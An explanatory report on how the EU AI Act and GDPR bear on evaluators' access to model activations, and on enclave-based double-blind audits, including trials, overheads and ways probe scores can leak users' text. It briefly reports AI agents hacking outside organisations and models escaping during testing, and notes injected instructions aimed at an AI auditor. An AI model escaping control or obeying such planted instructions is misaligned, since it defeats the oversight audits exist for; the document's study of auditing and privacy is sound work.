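So far, enforcement has mostly consisted of asking companies questions. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with companies as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers available if talks aren't enough. The AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that such requests covered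 security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

Some of the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic, after their AI agents hacked into outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption excludes such tests. If they are right, the Commission may also struggle to demand access to a model that a company is still testing.

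By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more details. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that it also asked whether new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If models' written reasoning becomes less informative, evaluators will have a stronger case for seeing activations. None of the reported requests was for access to a model, and the AI Office would have few people to use such access. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that 40 of its staff work on AI safety.

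The United States has no comparable federal law in force. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer, described three proposals in Congress that would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could study activations without taking copies away, which would avoid some of the risks of sending data to an outside auditor. But the evaluators might still see users' data, and the US has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR to limit what they do with it.

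### Are activations personal data?

The GDPR applies to personal data, any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that anybody is reasonably likely to use to identify them, taking into account cost, time and available technology.

Two well-known European documents apply this definition to language models, but both are mainly about trained models and their training data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a discussion paper that a language model's weights contain no personal data, because training breaks texts into tokens and stores statistical relationships between them rather than retrievable records about people. On this view, users can't demand that a company correct or delete their data in the weights, but they can demand this for the system's inputs and outputs.

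The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, was more cautious in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. It concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and that regulators must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting training data about individuals from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, even unintentionally, are both insignificant.

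The Hamburg argument doesn't apply well to activations. Weights result from training on an enormous number of texts, while a conversation's activations come from that conversation alone. This makes activations much closer to the system's inputs, which the Hamburg commissioner agrees are subject to the GDPR. Nikolaou and colleagues make a similar distinction, arguing that the same duties should apply to activations as to the prompt.

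The legal test, though, is whether someone could realistically identify a person, so a theorem about whether two prompts can ever produce the same vector doesn't settle it. The reconstruction experiments are better evidence. The risk they demonstrated is hardly insignificant by the Board's standard when someone holds every token's vector, even without the weights. It is lower when they hold only a single vector per prompt.

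Whether data is personal can also depend on who holds it. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data whose names have been replaced by codes may be personal for the organisation that can reverse the codes but not for a recipient that can't reasonably identify anyone. A provider that holds the users' accounts and messages clearly has personal data. An evaluator who receives only a count of flagged conversations usually doesn't, but one who receives every token's vector probably does, even without account names, because people often identify themselves in what they write.

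Neither the Hamburg paper nor the Board's opinion rules on activations from users' prompts, so this remains an interpretation, though it is the safer one for a company to act on.

### A month of activations from live chats

Suppose an external evaluator asks a provider for a month of live-chat activations from one layer of a model as wide as Llama-3-8B. If the service handles a million chats a day, averaging 1,000 tokens each, the activations would take up about 250 terabytes.

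Under the GDPR, the evaluator first needs a specific purpose for using the data. "Research on model internals" is too vague, but measuring how often an evaluation-awareness probe gives false alarms in real use would be specific enough. Users wrote their messages to get answers, so the provider must also show that using them for evaluation is compatible with that original purpose. The GDPR makes this easier for scientific research with proper safeguards, but a commercial safety audit may not qualify as scientific research.

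The provider also needs a legal basis:

- Consent works only for users who freely agree, and they may not be typical of all users.
- A legal obligation is a weak basis, because the AI Act requires evaluations but not the use of live chats, and a voluntary code can't create such an obligation.
- Legitimate interest is the most plausible. The provider must show a real interest, that the data is necessary to pursue it, and that users' rights don't outweigh it.

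Health data and other specially protected categories need a further justification in addition to a legitimate interest, such as explicit consent. A month of chats will certainly include messages like the invented one about lithium and kidney damage. The provider could try to filter them out but will miss some.

The request fails most clearly on minimisation, the rule that nobody may collect more personal data than the purpose requires. If the probe flags about 1% of chats, a random sample of 10,000 gives that rate to within about 0.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. That sample is one chat in 3,000, and its activations take up about 80 gigabytes. The evaluator doesn't need to receive even those activations, because the provider can run the probe and report how many chats it flagged. The provider's staff can also check the flagged chats for false alarms, if the evaluator trusts them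 to.

If the evaluator receives vectors, the parties need to set a date for deleting them, for instance as soon as the evaluator has checked the results. The European Commission's Code complicates deletion by requiring companies to keep descriptions and results of their evaluations for at least ten years after releasing a model. Their reports to the AI Office must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If an evaluation used live chats, those samples could be users' messages, and the provider would have to remove personal details or use samples from people who had agreed.

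Users can also ask for their data to be deleted before that date. The provider would then have to find the matching vectors and tell the evaluator to erase them, including any backups. This requires a record of which vectors came from which chat, and that record makes it easier to link the vectors to a person. A linear probe trained on many users' activations could probably be kept, since its few thousand weights are unlikely to reveal anyone's message. A translator or verbalizer trained on the same data can memorise far more text, so it would need to be tested before it could be kept.

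## Audits inside sealed hardware

An evaluator needs only a count to measure a probe's false-alarm rate on live chats. But if the provider does the counting, the evaluator can't tell whether it ran the agreed probe. The evaluator can check this if the probe runs in an enclave, a protected area whose contents the machine's operator can't read, because the hardware can prove to outsiders which program is running inside. The developer and the auditor agree on a program, load their confidential data into the enclave, and get back only what the program releases.

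### How an enclave audit works

An enclave's security starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how the chip uses them to sign an attestation, a report with a fingerprint of all the software in the enclave. Changing one line of that software changes the fingerprint. The manufacturer publishes certificates, so anyone can check that the signature came from a genuine chip. The chip also creates a separate key each time the enclave starts and uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory. Even the machine's operating system can't read that memory, as Anthropic notes in a paper on confidential inference.

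A fingerprint by itself shows only that some fixed program is running. To learn which program, someone has to build the software from its source code and check that it has the same fingerprint.

An audit then goes like this:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The auditor prepares the test prompts and the evaluation code. They can swap fake versions to check that the two programs fit together.
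2. One of them rents a machine and starts the enclave. This gives that party one special power, which is to switch it off.
3. Both request an attestation and compare the fingerprint with the one they expect.
4. Both upload their code and their secrets over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
5. Each reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both approve.
6. The enclave runs the program, sends the results to whoever the parties chose in advance, and shuts down.

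Step 5 is awkward when the code is secret. The developer's code reveals how the model is built, and the auditor's may reveal what the test looks for. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. For example, a hidden line can multiply two matrices but can't open a network connection.

### Three kinds of secret

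Work on these audits mostly concerns two parties, the model's owner and the evaluator. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) discusses what each wants to hide, such as the owner's weights and the evaluator's unpublished tests. An audit of live traffic also involves the users' text.

| Secret | Whose | How it could still get out |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer's | The auditor's code copies them into the results |
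| Test prompts | The auditor's | The developer's code stores them or sends them out |
| Chats and their activations | The users' | Both sides approve results detailed enough to rebuild the text |

Users don't take part in approving what the enclave exports. If the developer and the auditor agree to export every token's vector, the enclave will export it, and the auditor can rebuild the prompts outside the enclave. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, distinguish input privacy, which means that nobody sees what goes into a computation, from output privacy, which means that nobody can work out the input from the results. An enclave provides input privacy, but output privacy depends on what the program releases.

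A 2023 project on the French video site Dailymotion is a modest precedent for letting researchers study a platform's data without giving it to them. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how the researchers wrote their code using mock data, and the company reviewed the code and ran it on the real data. The researchers received only the answer, which was that the site's algorithm didn't disproportionately promote suggestive videos. The project didn't use an enclave, so the researchers had to trust the company to run their code properly.

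Even with an enclave, the provider could supply a flattering selection of chats, because an attestation covers the code and not where the data came from. That would be harder if the chats ran in enclaves too. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing such a service, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026). A provider that can't read its users' chats would also have to run its safety probes inside the enclave.

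### The trials with Anthropic and Google

The first trial took place in 2024. OpenMined, the nonprofit that develops the privacy software PySyft, worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. GPT-2 stood in for an unreleased Claude model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for a confidential test, so the trial involved no real secrets.

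Beers and Toner write that running the evaluation took under two hours. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the first-hand account by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Moving the files into the enclave, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest proposing, reviewing and approving the code. Anthropic could read the evaluation code but not the dataset. The outside researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a company would want to hide for a real product.

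The August 2026 trial used real secrets. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model. AVERI tested it on prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that produces benchmarks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it on its own prompts about harmful content. The MLCommons prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyber-attacks and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them. This mattered because evaluators who use a company's ordinary interface reveal their questions to the company, and those questions may end up in training data and inflate later scores. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares this to a student seeing the exam in advance.

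The model ran on a single H100 graphics processor in Google's cloud. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or responses. AVERI decrypted the responses and its staff graded them. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The trial therefore tested the procedure, and the public learned nothing about Gemini from it.

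It also fell short of the design in ways that all favoured Google. Rewriting the model's code to use only open-source components would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that it could neither inspect nor check against the approved list. If outsiders rebuild certain parts of the enclave's software, they get a different fingerprint, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also sign and verify the attestation. Enclaves are mainly meant to protect customers from the company that runs the machine, which in this case was also the company being tested.

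Both trials ran a model on test questions and returned its outputs but not its activations, so the auditors got black-box access with better secrecy. An enclave could in principle support activation probing, which Trask and colleagues list among the reasons evaluators may need a model's weights.

### Pour Demain's design for reading activations

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed an enclave audit that does include activations. The auditor's approved code can read and change them, calculate gradients, and record which parts of the model handle each token. Separate controls restrict and log what leaves the enclave. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a design with the same elements. According to the paper, the enclave hardware is ready for production use, but the layer for reading the model's internals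 still has to be built and tested.

The export controls in the ICML paper are meant to stop auditors from extracting the model. They could also protect users, but that may need different limits. A million activation vectors from the auditor's own test questions might reveal trade secrets without revealing anything about users. Even one vector from a live chat might reveal a user's diagnosis, though it might be of no use to a competitor.

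Pour Demain tested part of the design on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight H200 GPUs. It read the activations with vllm-lens, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that also supports probes and steering. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that turning on the enclave protection increased running time by 33% to 38%. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclaves and has an interest in the result. Only the 33% figure is clearly for GLM-5.1. The 38% figure comes from the paper's detailed timings, which seem to be for another model.

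| Setup | Without enclave | With enclave | Added by enclave | Same comparison for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary serving | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Recording switched off, no activation reading | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | – |
| Recording switched off, activations read | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

Most of the overhead comes from switching off the "recording". To produce one token, the main processor sends the graphics processor hundreds of small instructions. Serving software normally records this sequence once and replays it with a single instruction per token. The tool reads activations by running Python code after each layer, and a replayed recording skips that code, so the tool has to switch the recording off. The main processor then sends every instruction separately, and the enclave delays each one because it encrypts the traffic between the two processors.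 NVIDIA likewise says that encryption slows small units of work the most. Reading the activations adds only about five percentage points to the overhead.

These percentages leave out the larger slowdown from switching off the recording, which makes the model about 3.6 times slower even without an enclave. Reading activations in an enclave took 4.9 times as long as ordinary serving (2.168 s against 0.445 s). An auditor with a few thousand test prompts can accept that delay, but a provider couldn't accept it for all its traffic. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest switching off the recording only for the layers the auditor wants to read. Reflection's probe for cyber misuse, which is built into its serving system, reduced output by less than 5%, so most of the slowdown is probably avoidable.

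### How exact scores give away the activations

The simplest export rule would let auditors run any linear probe inside the enclave and take out only the scores. It fails if they can run enough probes. Suppose a vector has two entries, h = (h₁, h₂), and the auditor runs probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). The scores are 5 and 1, so

h₁ + h₂ = 5

h₁ − h₂ = 1

and h must be (3, 2). With 4,096 entries, the auditor stacks the weights of 4,096 probes as the rows of a square matrix W and the scores in a list s. Then

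Wh = s, so h = W⁻¹s

provided that no probe's weights are a combination of the others'. If the enclave returns probabilities, the auditor undoes the sigmoid first. Randomly chosen weights almost always work, so the enclave can't prevent this by rejecting probes that look suspicious.

An attacker who wants the text may need far fewer scores. A two-byte score has 16 bits, just short of the 17 needed to identify a token. If the scores were spread evenly, only about two candidate tokens would match each one. An attacker who has the model's weights or can query the model could compute the candidates' scores, go through the text token by token as SipIt does, and use a language model to choose between the matches. Real scores cluster, so more candidates would match each one, but a second probe would eliminate most of them.

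For a chat of 100 tokens, which takes at most 1,700 bits to write down, the possible exports compare as follows.

| What leaves the enclave | Bits |
|---|---|
| Every token's vector at one layer | 6.6 million |
| One vector for the whole chat | 65,536 |
| One two-byte score per token | 1,600 |
| One two-byte score for the whole chat | 16 |
| One yes-or-no flag | 1 |
| A count of flags among 10,000 chats | About 13, for all the chats together |

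A score for every token is therefore much closer to exporting the text than to exporting a flag.

### Rounding, averaging and limits on queries

Rounding seems an easy remedy, but it does little against someone who can run thousands of probes. Suppose the enclave rounds each score to the nearest multiple of δ, and the 4,096 probes have weights of length one at right angles to one another. Each score is then off by about δ/√12, and the rebuilt vector by about

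√4,096 × δ/√12 ≈ 18δ

With scores rounded to two decimal places, that is about 0.18. In the search for collisions in Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest last-layer vectors among five billion pairs were 0.62 apart, so the attacker could distinguish even those two prompts.

Yes-or-no answers are safer only if the auditor can't keep changing the threshold. An auditor who asks whether a score is above 0, then above 0.5, then above 0.25, halves the remaining range each time. Sixteen answers determine a two-byte score, and 65,536 determine the whole vector. The enclave should therefore fix the probe and its threshold before it processes any chats. Rounding scores is still worthwhile, partly because a dishonest program could hide a user's name in their last digits.

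Averaging over users removes much more. The average score of n chats is

(1/n) Σᵢ w·hᵢ = w·h̄

where h̄ is the average of their vectors. However many linear probes the auditor runs on the same group, the averages can reveal only h̄, which mixes all the users together.

The weak point is a second group that differs by one person. If 1,000 chats have an average score of 0.2130, and the same chats without one user's have an average of 0.2121, then that user's score is

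1,000 × 0.2130 − 999 × 0.2121 ≈ 1.1

with an error of at most 0.1 from rounding. If the enclave had rounded both averages to two decimals, the error could be as large as 10 and the subtraction would be useless. But an auditor who can form a thousand different groups from the same thousand chats gets a thousand equations and can solve for everyone's score more accurately. The groups should be large, and the parties should fix them in advance.

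Adding a little noise to each count also helps, and it reduces accuracy much less than adding noise to activations, because one chat can change a count by at most one. Noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 gives a count differential privacy with ε = 1, and barely affects a count of 100 flagged chats out of 10,000. But the values of ε add up, so 50 such counts on the same chats give only ε = 50, a much weaker privacy guarantee.

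A limit on the number of queries matters most because each answer can reveal more about a chat. Twenty two-byte scores taken out of the hardware carry 320 bits, enough for at most 18 arbitrary tokens, while a single yes-or-no flag carries one bit. The limit has to cover repeated audits and all the auditors together, since two auditors could pool their answers.

Some audits need a judgement that a simple count can't provide, such as whether a flagged chat was harmless. A language model inside the enclave could read the chat and return only a verdict. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes a similar AI auditor that inspects code and gives only yes-or-no answers. The material it reads may contain instructions meant to manipulate it, such as an order to answer "true". The proposal doesn't prevent this, but the signed transcript records the attempt.

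### Running a probe under encryption

A linear probe is simple enough to run without an enclave, using encryption that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. In some schemes, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum:

E(x) · E(y) = E(x + y), and so E(x)ᵏ = E(kx)

The auditor encrypts the probe's weights and sends them to the provider, which holds the activations. If the weights are (5, −1) and the activations are (2, 3), the provider computes

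E(5)² · E(−1)³ = E(10 − 3) = E(7)

and returns the result, which only the auditor can decrypt. The auditor learns the score, 7, and the provider learns neither the weights nor the score. With 4,096 entries, this takes 4,096 such powers for each vector, after scaling and rounding the activations to whole numbers. This is practical because the model itself runs unencrypted on the provider's machines.

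But because the probe's weights are encrypted, the provider can't tell a real probe from weights chosen to extract the activations. An auditor could send (1, 0), then (0, 1), and read the activations one at a time. Only a limit on queries would stop this. The auditor also can't tell whether the provider used activations from the right model and chats.

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, could in principle reassure the auditor. But MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* says such proofs slow inference by several orders of magnitude, and treats enclaves as the practical alternative. *Auditor in a box* adds that cryptographic methods require a formal specification of the computation, which is hard to write for a question like "was this chat harmless?".

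### Who still has to be trusted

Enclaves replace trust in the other party with trust in the chip's manufacturer. An attacker who obtained the manufacturer's secret keys could sign a false attestation, and a manufacturer working with the cloud company could read everything. The lowest layers of the chip's software are also closed-source. Trask and colleagues think this is tolerable because that software is the same for every customer, so a cloud company can't alter it to target one customer.

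The chips may be less secure than their makers intend. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, finds that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, though it still makes attacks harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is unclear how well current versions would withstand a determined attacker, and suggests that secure evaluations could need new chips. A company that wants to read an auditor's prompts has physical access to the machines and plenty of time.

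Some attacks extract information through side channels, which are traces such as timing and power use, without accessing the encrypted memory. Researchers have already estimated users' ages from the power consumption of a shared graphics processor. Large models add another side channel, because the timing of messages between many processors could reveal how a model is built. Trask and colleagues list this problem as unsolved in their account of the 2024 trial.

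Code review may be the weakest part in practice. Attestation proves only that the approved program ran, so if the reviewers missed a line that writes prompts into the results, attestation wouldn't reveal it. In 2024 the reviewers had a short script to check, but a commercial model's serving software is far larger, and AVERI couldn't read all of it in the Google trial. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review, rather than computing power, now limit these audits.

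Some services already sell enclave-based inference, but that label guarantees little by itself. In late 2026, the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, which passes prompts on to many AI providers, then disconnected three of those providers. According to Miller, one was apparently Phala, which runs only enclave-based inference. The hardware didn't necessarily fail, since a prompt can also leak before it reaches the enclave.

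Users can't review the code themselves, but others can review it for them if the provider publishes its source code and keeps a public log of attestations. Miller describes how an outsider can use these to check later what ran on a given day. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a similar public registry for test results, so that users can check whether the model they are talking to is the one that passed the audit.
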